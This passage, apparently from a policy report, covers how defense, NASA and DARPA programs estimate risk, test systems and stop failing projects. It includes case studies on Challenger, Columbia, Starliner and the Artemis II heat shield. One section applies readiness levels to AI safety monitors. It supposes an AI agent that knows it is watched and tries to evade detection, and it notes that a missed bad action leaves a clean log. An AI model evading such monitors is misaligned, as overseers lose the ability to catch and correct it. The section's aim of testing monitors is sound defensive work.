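Analysts start with the project's schedule, a network of tasks in which some cannot begin until others end. They give each task a cost and a range of possible durations. Then they add specific risks, each with a probability and a penalty, such as a 20% chance that a valve fails its test and delays the project by three months. A computer simulates the project thousands of times, drawing a duration for every task and randomly choosing which risks occur. Each run produces a total cost and a launch date. Later launches tend to cost more because the project pays its engineers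 for longer.

Suppose a project costs less than $600 million in 8,000 of 10,000 simulation runs and launches by June 2030 in 7,800. If cost and date were unrelated, about 6,240 runs would meet both limits. Because late runs are usually also expensive, the overlap is larger, say 7,000 runs. The joint confidence level for that budget and date is 70%, which is NASA's standard for a baseline. NASA gives the project manager a smaller budget than the baseline, and headquarters may hold the difference in reserve, according to GAO.

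If the estimates were accurate, about seven projects in ten would finish within both their cost and schedule limits. In 2025 GAO reviewed 53 major projects that had completed development since 2009 or were in its final phase. Thirty, or 57%, kept their development costs less than 15% above the baseline, the point at which NASA must notify Congress. This is easier than meeting both limits, because it allows smaller overruns and doesn't count launch delays. If each project had truly had a 70% chance of meeting both limits, about 37 of the 53 would have done so. The comparison is rough, since some projects set their baselines before NASA adopted the method, but it suggests that the estimates have been too optimistic.

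The 70% figure also doesn't show how bad the other 30% of outcomes might be. Three projects for Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon, accounted for nearly $7 billion in overruns, almost half the total for all 53 projects. In 2026 the Orion crew capsule alone accounted for almost three-quarters of the roughly $4.7 billion in overruns on projects in development. To get some warning of such large overruns, NASA could also report the cost that only one in 20 runs of the same simulation exceeds.

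The simulation can include only the risks that someone thought to list. In early 2026 NASA revised its plans for three Artemis missions and paused work on three related projects, which are changes that a project team would not normally put in its model. NASA also expects a project to finish developing its technology before KDP C. A team that wrongly believes it has done so will enter durations that are too short, and the simulation will turn that error into a probability that looks precise.

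### Readiness levels for machine learning and safety methods

In 2022 Alexander Lavin and colleagues published a readiness scale for machine learning, adapted from the one used for spacecraft. It has ten levels, from 0 for basic research to 9 for deployment, with a review at each one, and reviewers can send a project back to an earlier level. The scale suits a team that trains its own model for one job, but it fits less well when an agency builds on a general-purpose model that another company can replace at any time.

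A safety method needs its own definition of a relevant environment. The monitor described earlier, which flags an AI agent's bad actions, might reach level 4 by catching planted ones in a laboratory. The level 6 test would have to include whatever is most likely to defeat the monitor, so testers would need an agent that knows it is being monitored and has some reason to evade detection. At level 7 the monitor would watch real work at full volume, and the staff who would normally handle its alarms would have to keep up with them.

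Level 9 is the hardest to carry over to AI safety. Everyone on the range can see a seeker miss a tank, but a monitor that misses a bad action produces the same log as on a day when nothing happened, so a year of quiet operation is very weak evidence that the monitor works. The operator would have to keep planting bad actions in live work and counting how many the monitor catches, much as inspectors test airport security by sending fake weapons through the scanners.

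A monitor's rating would also have to name the model, the tools the agent can use and the kind of work the agent does. Under GAO's definition, a proven technology becomes critical again when a program uses it in a new way. Applying a monitor that worked on last year's model to a new model is a new use, so its rating should lapse when the company releases the new model, even if less than six months have passed.

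Besides the level, the decision authority would need to know how many of the bad actions the monitor caught, how many harmless ones it flagged, and how many trials produced those figures. The authority could then estimate s and f and work out how much a pass should change the odds. Testers would also have to attack the monitor and the safeguards around it together, because separate ratings would not reveal a blind spot they share.

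## Test results, independent testers and the evidence leaders accepted

Readiness ratings and cost simulations are only as reliable as the test results behind them, and the reliability of those results depends on who ran the tests and how free they were to report a failure. A weapon's developer produces most of the early evidence about it. As the weapon approaches full production, the Pentagon relies more on testers who had no part in building it.

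### Who tests a weapon

Developmental testing comes first. Contractors and government engineers use it to find faults while they can still change the design cheaply. They would check, for instance, whether the heat-seeking missile from the earlier example loses its target in the rain.

Operational testing comes later, and only the government conducts it, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Testers normally give ordinary soldiers missiles from the first small production run to use in realistic conditions. They then judge whether the missile is effective (soldiers can destroy tanks with it) and suitable (soldiers can keep it working in the field). Separate live-fire tests show how much damage a weapon does and how well a vehicle protects its crew.

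The military services run operational tests on their own weapons, and their reports have sometimes played down bad news. In an early review, GAO found 22 cases in which test reports written before production were not always current, complete or accurate. For example, the Army found that a rocket launcher's ammunition trailer tipped over when fully loaded and moving at normal speed, but its report did not explain how serious the problem was.

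In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to oversee these tests. Under the U.S. Code, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for any removal. The director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, can take their views straight to the secretary of defense, and may see any Pentagon record they need.

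The services still run the tests, but a major program cannot begin operational testing until the director has approved the test plan and its funding in writing. The director also decides how many units the program must buy for testing. Under the U.S. Code, the contractor's employees may take part in the tests only by doing jobs they would do in wartime, such as repairs, and an assessment based only on computer simulation doesn't count as an operational test.

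In the report required before full-rate production, the director must also judge whether the tests were adequate. The secretary and the congressional defense committees must receive the same text. A parallel section of the U.S. Code requires a report on survivability tests before production can expand.

### What happens after a bad rating

The law requires DOT&E to submit a report, but the report doesn't have to be favorable. In its annual report for 2007, DOT&E said that it had sent Congress reports on 144 systems since 1983 and had rated 103 of them (72%) suitable. Of the eight systems it reported on that year, seven were effective but only four were suitable. Charles McQueary, then the director, attributed most of the problems to poor reliability.

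These counts cover only the ratings, so they don't show how often the department bought an unsuitable system anyway. It evidently did so at times. In 2006 DOT&E commissioned a study to estimate the costs of unsuitable systems and how much of those costs the department could have avoided, which Lo, Balaban and colleagues describe in *Cost of Unsuitability*.

In November 2000 DOT&E rated the Marine Corps' V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, effective but not suitable. That December a crash killed four Marines, the second fatal Osprey crash that year, and the Pentagon postponed full-rate production. It approved full-rate production only in 2005, after the aircraft had passed a new round of operational tests. The crashes clearly influenced the delay, so it can't be attributed to the rating alone.

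The F-35 fighter passed its full-rate production review more easily. DOT&E's annual reports had repeatedly found that too few of the jets were ready to fly. In early 2024 the office finished its report on the initial operational tests, which DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* describes as informing the full-rate decision for a $2 trillion program. The Pentagon approved full-rate production that March, after Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft under low-rate production. The department had complied with the law, but the review came too late to stop much.

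DOT&E has complained that many programs also enter operational testing with serious problems from earlier tests unresolved. About a third of the programs tested in fiscal 2014 had no problems that hurt their ratings, according to DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*. About half of the newly discovered effectiveness problems could not have been found in developmental testing because they appeared only under realistic combat conditions.

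### Bringing testers in earlier

GAO argued in December 2025 that the Pentagon uses testers too late, when they can only identify faults in a weapon that already exists. Officials in nearly half of the programs GAO examined said they had not consulted testers when writing their acquisition strategy. That strategy shapes the contract, which determines what data the government can get. Air Force testers said they had sometimes needed an extra year of negotiation to obtain a contractor's data and models. Navy testers said some programs put off contacting them while working through technical problems, which is when outside testers would be most useful.

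GAO made 13 recommendations, including that programs consult testers from the start, test in repeated rounds and collect users' opinions throughout. It also wants testers to have access to digital twins, computer models that engineers keep matched to the real system. The Pentagon accepted seven recommendations and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which called for written agreements with users, because it thought its policy already covered this. The Pentagon also objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays, and GAO clarified that the delays have several causes, including technical problems that programs discover late.

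The advice is sound but limited. If DOT&E's figure for 2014 is typical, earlier testing could at best reveal about half of the new effectiveness problems sooner. Finding the rest would still require a realistic test at the end. Testers who are involved early may also find it harder to criticize a plan they helped make. Congress anticipated a version of this problem, so the director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it.

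### A smaller office and a new route around it

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop every function the law did not require and cut its staff. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office went from 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30.

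GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that DOT&E later recovered to 45 positions and that its oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the office went from about two programs per civilian position to almost four.

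The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on too many programs, some in fields they did not know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A break in a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO described a risk and did not identify any faulty weapon that testing had missed. A year would be too short to expect one, since a missed fault may be discovered only when troops use the weapon.

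DOT&E already did not oversee many newer programs. In February 2026, it was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 active efforts in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's rapid pathway, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff worried that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational tests.

In December 2025 Congress created a legal way to skip the initial operational test. PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces the provision, which covers programs the secretary designates and new programs for software and related hardware. These programs combine developmental and operational testing under one strategy. DOT&E gets unrestricted access to all the raw test data but can no longer require its approval of a test plan first.

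For software that changes every few weeks, continuous access to data may well be more useful than one large test. But DOT&E loses its main way to make program managers run a test they would rather avoid, and it no longer has the staff to review much more data.

### Challenger

NASA has no testing office with DOT&E's powers. Before a crewed launch, NASA managers and contractors hold a readiness review, and a senior official decides whether to fly. Several of the agency's most disputed decisions involved faults seen on earlier flights.

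The space shuttle Challenger launched on January 28, 1986, and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven. Each of its two solid-fuel boosters was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers had not expected gas to reach the rings, but it had damaged them on several earlier flights.

The evening before the launch, with a freezing night forecast, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. The rings had been at 53°F on the coldest launch so far, which also had the worst gas leak. The engineers' bench tests showed that cold rubber springs back slowly. When they squeezed a ring and released it at 75°F, it lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not resealed after ten minutes.

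The engineers had not tested a joint at the temperature expected the next day, and their charts did not plot damage against temperature for every flight. The charts included one flight that had leaked gas at 75°F, which NASA's booster managers cited to argue that temperature did not explain the leaks. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later included the undamaged flights in the comparison. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300. The engineers had the data for this comparison on the night of the call.

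NASA's managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol asked for time to confer privately. A senior Thiokol executive told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. The top officials who made the final decision never heard that the engineers had objected.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, gives the best-known explanation of why NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings. Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gone through a "normalization of deviance," in which people come to accept a result that their own standards once treated as a fault. She rejected the common view that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. Standards could slip in this way without anyone breaking a rule. After each damaged ring, engineers investigated, calculated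 that the seal still had a margin, recorded the damage as an acceptable risk, and judged the next flight by the new standard.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the launch recommendation. In *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), McDonald writes that managers overrode a clear warning under pressure from NASA, their customer. The commission had similarly found in 1986 that Thiokol's management reversed its position to accommodate NASA.

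Vaughan's account is convincing about the years before the launch, when engineers themselves helped to classify the damage as acceptable. It is less convincing about the night before the launch, because the engineers said that the cold was abnormal. Vaughan argues that both sides were applying NASA's usual demand for numerical evidence, which the engineers couldn't meet. That may explain why the managers felt they were behaving properly. But contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, and this time the people who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe.

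### Columbia

Seventeen years later, on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. NASA's design rules required that nothing strike the orbiter, but foam had come off on most of the flights for which the agency had good images, and mission managers regarded it as a maintenance problem. Two flights earlier, a large piece had come off the same part of the tank, and the program had not classed it as an in-flight anomaly.

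While the crew was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage using a program called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's tiles. Its data came from tests with small projectiles. A slide the engineers showed to managers gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. Crater predicted severe damage, but the engineers discounted the result because they knew the program usually overestimated. They also had little evidence about the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material.

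The engineers wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. NASA's managers dropped the requests, partly because no one had shown that the pictures were necessary, which was hard to show without them. The managers accepted the conclusion that the strike did not endanger the flight. On February 1 Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

That July, investigators fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a real leading-edge panel at over 500 miles an hour. It made a hole about 16 inches across. NASA could have run this test at any time in the previous two decades, though not during the two-week flight.

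The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked Vaughan to testify and adopted much of her argument about normalization. But it also gave considerable weight to schedule pressure from NASA's leaders, who had set February 2004 as the date for completing a core section of the International Space Station. Reporting the foam loss as a serious anomaly could have delayed the flights needed to meet that date. Managers who are short of time have a reason to accept a familiar fault, so Vaughan's explanation and McDonald's are more compatible than they look.

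### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule carries astronauts to the space station under a contract in which Boeing owns the vehicle and NASA certifies it. On its first uncrewed flight, in 2019, Starliner had two software errors and an unexpected loss of communications, according to NASA, and never reached the station. A second uncrewed flight docked in 2022, although several thrusters shut down on the way. NASA approved a crewed flight without a full explanation for the thruster problems. It also knew before that launch that one thruster line was leaking helium and judged the leak small enough to accept.

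Starliner launched on June 5, 2024, with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard for a test planned to last eight to 14 days, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*. On the approach to the station, five of its 28 small maneuvering thrusters failed and the crew temporarily lost some control of the capsule. The capsule docked after controllers recovered four of the thrusters.

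NASA then had to decide whether the two astronauts should come home in Starliner. Engineers fired a similar thruster repeatedly on the ground and found that heat had made a seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant. Boeing argued that the capsule was safe. NASA could not predict how the thrusters would behave on the way down, so in August it decided to bring the capsule back empty. It landed safely, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX craft after nine months in space. The safe landing doesn't show that NASA was too cautious, because a single success is weak evidence about the risk of such a descent.

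In February 2026 NASA declared Starliner's crewed flight test a Type A mishap, its most serious category. NASA gave Challenger and Columbia the same classification, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), although nobody on Starliner was hurt. Military Aerospace's *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) reports that investigators identified hardware failures, gaps in qualification testing and cultural problems. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, also held the agency responsible. "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space," he said in NASA's announcement.

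### The Artemis II heat shield

The Orion capsule returned from its first trip around the Moon, without a crew, in December 2022. Its heat shield should have charred and worn away gradually, but inspectors found more than 100 places where chunks of charred material had come off, some more than an inch deep. The heat had also melted and eroded some of the bolts that hold Orion to its service module, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). The next flight, Artemis II, was to carry four astronauts, and its heat shield was already built.

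NASA spent about two years looking for the cause of the heat shield's char loss. The shield has 186 blocks of a material called Avcoat, which gives off gas as it heats. Where the Avcoat wasn't porous enough, gas built up inside and cracked it. More porous areas did not lose char in the same way, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, which supported this explanation. Engineers reproduced the cracking on test blocks in a heated jet of gas. They blamed Orion's "skip" re-entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises and comes down again, because it gave gas time to build up. Sensors from the first flight showed that the cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature throughout.

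NASA considered replacing the shield with a more porous one but decided to keep the existing shield and bring Orion down more steeply. This cut the distance the capsule could travel after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which left fewer places to land if the weather turned bad. An independent review team agreed with NASA about the cause of the cracking. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had researched heat shields at NASA, argued publicly that the agency still did not understand the cracking well enough to put people on board.

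NASA had no evidence from an uncrewed flight of this kind of shield on the new path. No ground facility can heat a full-size Orion shield as a return from the Moon does, and another uncrewed flight would have taken years and cost billions of dollars. So the first full test of NASA's solution was the return of Artemis II on April 10, 2026. The day before, the flight director, Jeff Radigan, had said, "It's 13 minutes of things that have to go right" (Gioino, 2026).

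The crew landed safely. Inspectors later found char loss in about nine places, according to *Raumfahrt* (2026). Paul Hill of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent body that advises NASA, called the shield's condition "highly satisfying." NASA is still switching to more porous Avcoat for Artemis III.

The safe landing alone is weak evidence that NASA made the right decision. Suppose a critic had put the chance of a disaster at one in 20 and NASA had put it at one in 1,000. One safe landing multiplies the odds in NASA's favor by 0.999 / 0.95, or about 1.05. The drop from over 100 damaged places to about nine is much better evidence, because NASA's explanation predicted less damage on the new path, but NASA did not have that evidence until it had flown the crew.

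NASA had a better case before this launch than before Challenger's launch or during Columbia's flight. It had stopped flying while it looked for a cause, reproduced the damage and made a change as a result. Whether that case justified risking four lives depends on how likely a disaster was, and reasonable engineers disagreed about that.

### Why the same mistakes recur

Successful flights made the shuttle's faults look less dangerous than they were. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. A vehicle with a one-in-nine chance of disaster on every flight would still have a 6% chance of completing 24 flights safely, so the record couldn't rule out a risk that high. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, found NASA managers who put the risk at one in 100,000 and working engineers who put it nearer one in 100. Over its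 history, the shuttle had two disasters in 135 flights.

The damage found after safe flights was also more useful evidence than the safe landings. An eroded O-ring or a dent from foam is a near miss and should raise the estimated risk, but managers counted it as another safe flight. NASA examined the near miss on Artemis I more closely, measuring the damage and asking what would make it worse.

Analysis can stand in for a test when the conditions are close to those that engineers have already tested. Crater failed because the foam was 640 times the size of anything in its data, and the Challenger engineers had no launch data below 53°F. The Artemis II calculations also went beyond past experience, but toward conditions that NASA's explanation predicted would be easier on the heat shield. The legal ban on using simulation as the sole evidence for a weapon is cruder, since some simulations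 are reliable, but a program manager can't get around it by expressing confidence in a model.

The most damaging habit is making doubters prove that a system is unsafe. In the earlier example of a very harmful failure, the agency had to be more than 99% sure that a system was safe before approving it. A manager who stops only when somebody is 99% sure of a disaster will approve anything with more than a 1% chance of being safe. Few managers would defend that rule, but they can end up following it if they treat the launch as settled and ask an engineer with incomplete data for proof. In August 2024 NASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to bring the crew home in Starliner, and it could do so partly because another spacecraft was available.

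### What gives testers' findings weight

Testers' findings matter most when officials must receive them before releasing funds. DOT&E can't stop a weapon program, but the Pentagon can't legally begin full production without its report. The Thiokol engineers who objected to the Challenger launch had no such standing, and their objection never reached the officials who decided. NASA's safety advisory panel was established by law, but the agency can fly without waiting for its findings. A contract can provide some of the same protection. DARPA, for instance, uses independent reviewers to check the claims of the quantum computing companies it funds.

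DOT&E has a right to the Pentagon's records, but that right doesn't automatically cover a contractor's models, which is why Air Force testers could wait a year for them. People who test frontier AI models for the US government face the same difficulty, because private companies own the models. Testers can also have trouble getting data they have a legal right to see, as DOT&E's staff did with test data for about two months in 2025.

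The law protects funding for independent testing less than it appears to. The president's budget must show DOT&E's funding separately, so Congress can see a cut, but each weapon program pays for its own operational tests. Managers of an over-budget program therefore have a reason to want fewer tests. DOT&E's director can resist only by refusing to approve the test plan. At NASA, the Columbia board found that the shuttle program paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it, and recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding.

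Public reports let people outside the agency notice when testers are losing capacity. DOT&E must send Congress an annual report by January 31, including a public version. In the report for 2007, McQueary told Congress that the office had too few staff to do what the law required. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March, under an official performing the director's duties. Its introduction commits the office to supporting the secretary's plan for faster acquisition but does not mention that the office had lost most of its civilian positions. Congress had also asked DOT&E to report on how the reorganization affected testing within 60 days of the 2026 spending law. The office had not delivered that report by May 2026, and GAO provided the public account of the cuts.

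## Tying payment to results: DARPA phases and NASA milestone payments

Independent testers can warn an agency that a project is failing, but the contract determines how easily the agency can stop paying for it. DARPA usually pays a team for its work one phase at a time, so if the team fails partway through a phase, DARPA has still paid for the attempt. When NASA wanted private companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station, it paid them a fixed sum for each agreed milestone they completed and nothing for unfinished work. If a company failed before reaching a milestone, the company and its investors bore the loss.

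### How a DARPA program releases money

A DARPA program begins with a manager's answers to Heilmeier's questions. Besides giving the cost and the "exams," the manager must explain how people handle the problem today, what is new about the approach, what the risks are and how long the work will take. Applicants at both DARPA and ARPA-E answer much the same questions, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

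The manager then publishes a call for proposals that splits the program into phases and sets targets for each one. Suppose DARPA wants a better detector for buried mines. In the first phase, a team might have to find 70% of the mines in a dry field with no more than one false alarm per 100 square meters. In the next phase, it might have to find 90% in wet soil with half as many false alarms. Each target includes a limit on false alarms because a detector that beeped constantly would find every mine.

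The contract typically pays for the first phase and gives the government an option on the later ones. Funding stops at the end of each phase unless the manager exercises the option. ARPA-E instead sets aside the full cost of a project, often three years' worth, in the first year, because Congress might cut the agency's budget to zero. Its projects therefore continue unless someone ends them.

In practice, a go/no-go criterion leaves the manager more freedom than its name suggests. When an ARPA-E team misses a milestone, the program director (the agency's name for a program manager) tries to find out why, and may lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. If a team meets its milestones too easily, the director may make the later ones harder. The National Academies defend this freedom because an agency that had to end every project after two bad quarters could lose a good one whose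 lead researcher had been ill. But the manager who judges a team has often also designed the program and chosen the team, so outsiders can't easily tell patience from favoritism.

Some economists doubt that researchers should work under such targets. Gustavo Manso has argued that strict rules for ending projects suit incremental work, whereas people exploring new ideas need time and room to fail. Some evidence from biomedicine supports this. Scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who may change direction freely, publish more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose federal grants fix their aims in advance. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge this evidence but argue that at DARPA and ARPA-E the program managers do the exploring, by choosing a new problem and funding several risky approaches to it.

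They also limit the method to goals with measurable progress. They think it would suit the federal BRAIN Initiative poorly, because that program aims to revolutionize scientists' understanding of the brain, and nobody can measure understanding.

### The end of Liberty Lifter

In June 2025 DARPA ended Liberty Lifter, a program to build a cargo seaplane that could take off and land in rough seas. The aircraft would have carried as much as the Air Force's C-17 jet, which can lift more than 170,000 pounds, and flown low over the water for most of its journey. DARPA had hired two teams to produce competing designs, one led by General Atomics and the other by Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing subsidiary (DARPA, 2023).

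In late 2023 DARPA rearranged the program so that the teams would address the main technical risks earlier. A few months later it dropped General Atomics. Aurora continued with simulations and scale models, and built and stress-tested samples of the boatbuilding materials it meant to use.

In early 2025 DARPA gave Aurora a further $25 million order, according to Military Aerospace's *Aurora progresses on job to build large seaplane with complex controls* (2025). Under the plan on DARPA's *Liberty Lifter* page that February, Aurora would refine the design and begin buying parts with long delivery times. A preliminary design review would follow in the last three months of 2025, and the first flight in fiscal 2029. The original plan was to build the aircraft by 2027.

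DARPA stopped the program about four months after placing the order, without waiting for the design review. It had spent about $98 million in all, according to Military Times' *DARPA ends cargo seaplane program, eyes new uses for tech* (2025).

Christopher Kent, the program manager, said the findings validated the original idea because they showed that builders could make such an aircraft with much cheaper methods. But Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director, said the program had failed to "meet its metrics" and that manufacturing and other parts of the work had been harder than expected. *First Take, July 14, 2025* (Wall and Anselmo, 2025) reported that DARPA had decided the full-size aircraft was not cost-effective or feasible.

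These accounts can all be true. The models may have shown that the seaplane would fly while the manufacturing work showed that it would cost too much. But nobody named the metrics that the program missed, so outsiders can't check whether DARPA applied a criterion it had set in advance or lost interest. Winchell had become director only in May, a month before the program ended, and may have found it easier to stop because he had no earlier decision to defend.

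DARPA does not appear to publish how often it stops programs. According to Aerospace America, Winchell said, "Some 70% of programs don't meet their metrics," but this is not a termination rate, because a program can miss a metric and continue with a new one. He gave the figure in a conference talk, without a definition or a period. An evaluator would most need to know how many of the programs DARPA stopped would have worked and how many of those it continued did not, and even a real termination rate would not show this.

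### The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

In mid-2024 DARPA expanded a small pilot into the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI), which checks claims in phases rather than choosing a winner. A quantum computer calculates with qubits, units that follow the rules of quantum physics and could let it solve some problems far faster than an ordinary computer. Today's qubits make frequent errors, which many companies say they can overcome. QBI is meant to find out whether any of them can build a "utility-scale" machine, one whose results are worth more than it costs, by 2033.

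The companies make their qubits in very different ways, using, for example, trapped ions, single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light, so DARPA can't give them all the same laboratory test. Each company has to make its own case in three stages, and DARPA caps the payment for each stage.

| Stage | What the company does | Maximum payment | Companies on October 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
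| A | Describes a utility-scale computer and a plausible way to build it soon | $1 million | Google Quantum AI, Quandela |
| B | Writes a research plan that covers the risks, how to reduce them and the prototypes this requires | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
| C | Works with the government to verify that it can build the computer as designed and operate it as intended | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

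DARPA planned six months for Stage A of its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative and a year for Stage B. By November 2025 it had put 15 companies through Stage A and 11 into Stage B, according to Washington Technology's *11 companies move to second stage of DARPA’s Quantum Benchmarking Initiative* (2025). Four of those 11 moved up to Stage C, the final stage, in October 2026, according to *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026). The other seven were still in Stage B. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had reached Stage C earlier, through the pilot. The planned lengths are not strict deadlines, since Google joined Stage A in September 2025 and was still there 13 months later.

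The early stages cost far less than the last one. By March 2026 DARPA had evaluated 20 companies. If each had received the full $1 million for Stage A, the total would have been $20 million, and 11 full Stage B awards would add $165 million. The combined $185 million is less than the $300 million maximum for a single company in Stage C. Sending all 20 companies straight to Stage C could have cost $6 billion.

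A DARPA team examines the plans throughout. In Stage B it checks whether a company's research plan could meet the next year's milestones and lead to a useful computer by 2033. Joe Altepeter, who founded the program, said that a full-size independent verification and validation (IV&V) team would evaluate the companies in real time during Stage C. DARPA's *Companies targeting quantum computers* says this team will test the companies' hardware. According to IBM (2026), the experts also examine a company's systems engineering and its machine's overall architecture.

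DARPA has an open call for outside organizations to help with the checking. The reviewers are independent of the companies but not of DARPA, which selects and pays them, so they lack the separate legal standing of the Pentagon's operational test office. DARPA promises to share the reviewers' findings with other parts of the US government but has not promised to publish them.

DARPA judges each company in QBI on its own merits and says that several, one or none may succeed. The reviewers therefore have no reason to compare a machine that uses trapped ions with one that uses light. The companies compete only for funding, since DARPA will evaluate viable approaches as long as it has money.

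For the same reason, a company's absence from the list doesn't mean it failed. DARPA takes a company off the list when it completes a stage and adds it again only after signing a contract for the next one. Companies also started at different times, and DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) said that more would probably enter Stage B. So the drop from 15 companies in Stage A to 11 in Stage B doesn't mean that four failed. A company that failed would also disappear from the list, so outsiders can't tell from the list alone why a company is missing.

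DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will build a useful machine by 2033, partly because the companies face different obstacles. If six companies each had an independent 11% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%. So the forecast could be right even if each company is unlikely to succeed. If all six depended on the same unsolved problem, the chance that at least one would succeed would stay at 11%.

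Altepeter left the post before any company had finished Stage C. In March 2026, DARPA replaced him with his deputy, Micah Stoutimore, under its policy of limited terms (DARPA, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality*, 2026). Promoting a deputy who had been there from the start preserved some continuity. But a DARPA manager who sets the criteria for a seven-year goal will generally be gone by the last gate, and the successor must decide how strictly to interpret those criteria.

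### How often ARPA-E changes or ends projects

ARPA-E's internal records show much more about how an agency uses its gates. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used them in *Know when to fold 'em* to study how staff abandoned, shrank or expanded projects after funding them. They had already worked with the records as consultants to the National Academies, whose 2017 review contains many of the detailed numbers.

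ARPA-E had started 471 projects by the end of 2015, and 234 had finished. The average award was $2.3 million and the largest was $9.1 million. Every quarter, each team reported its progress and the program director rated the project by color. Green meant the project was on track, yellow meant it had missed milestones but could recover, and red meant it had missed major go/no-go milestones and might not recover.

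ARPA-E's directors changed projects often but seldom ended them. On average, a project's budget grew by $0.2 million and its schedule by half a year. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, since the agency's database did not record changes to a milestone's target or date. ARPA-E ended 25 projects early, which is either about 6% or about 11% of completed projects, because the National Academies give the total as both 440 and 234.

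Poor performance was the best predictor of a change to a project. Goldstein and Kearney found that directors adjusted projects, especially their timelines, more in response to bad results than to good ones. Of the 25 projects that ended early, 22 finished with a red rating. A change of program director did not predict an early end. About 70% of projects had at least one such change, and the Academies found no sign that it hurt them.

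A red rating was a serious warning, but many projects recovered from it. The table gives the chance of each rating in the next quarter.

| Rating now | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of red projects had a better rating three months later. If the chance of improving stayed the same each quarter, more than half would improve within six months (1 − 0.66², or 56%). A rule that automatically ended projects after one red quarter would therefore have ended many that recovered. The table somewhat overstates how often projects recovered, because those that ARPA-E ended on red had no later rating to count. A rating could also improve because the director had replaced a hard milestone with an easier one. The consultants found that milestone changes and ratings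 were related, but they couldn't determine which caused the other.

The 2020 study also found that projects whose budget or timeline ARPA-E had cut produced fewer short-term results, such as patents and papers, than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. The most natural explanation is that directors cut the right projects, but a cut also disrupts the work, and a team that planned for three years and gets two may have nothing ready to publish. The data can't fully separate these explanations, and short-term results are a poor measure for an agency that hopes for a few large successes.

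Congress gave ARPA-E's staff less room to avoid these decisions than it gave DARPA's. The law requires go/no-go milestones and obliges program directors to recommend restructuring or ending projects that fall short, but it doesn't require ARPA-E to tell the public much about those projects. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) summarizes a new National Academies review, which recommends that the agency publish more of what it learned from projects that missed their milestones.

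### Paying per milestone: NASA's commercial cargo program

NASA traditionally develops spacecraft under contracts in which it reimburses a company's labor and material costs and pays a fee on top. If the work takes twice as long as planned, NASA pays for the extra time. These contracts suit projects so uncertain that no company would agree to a fixed price, but they give the company little reason to hurry or to admit that a design is not working.

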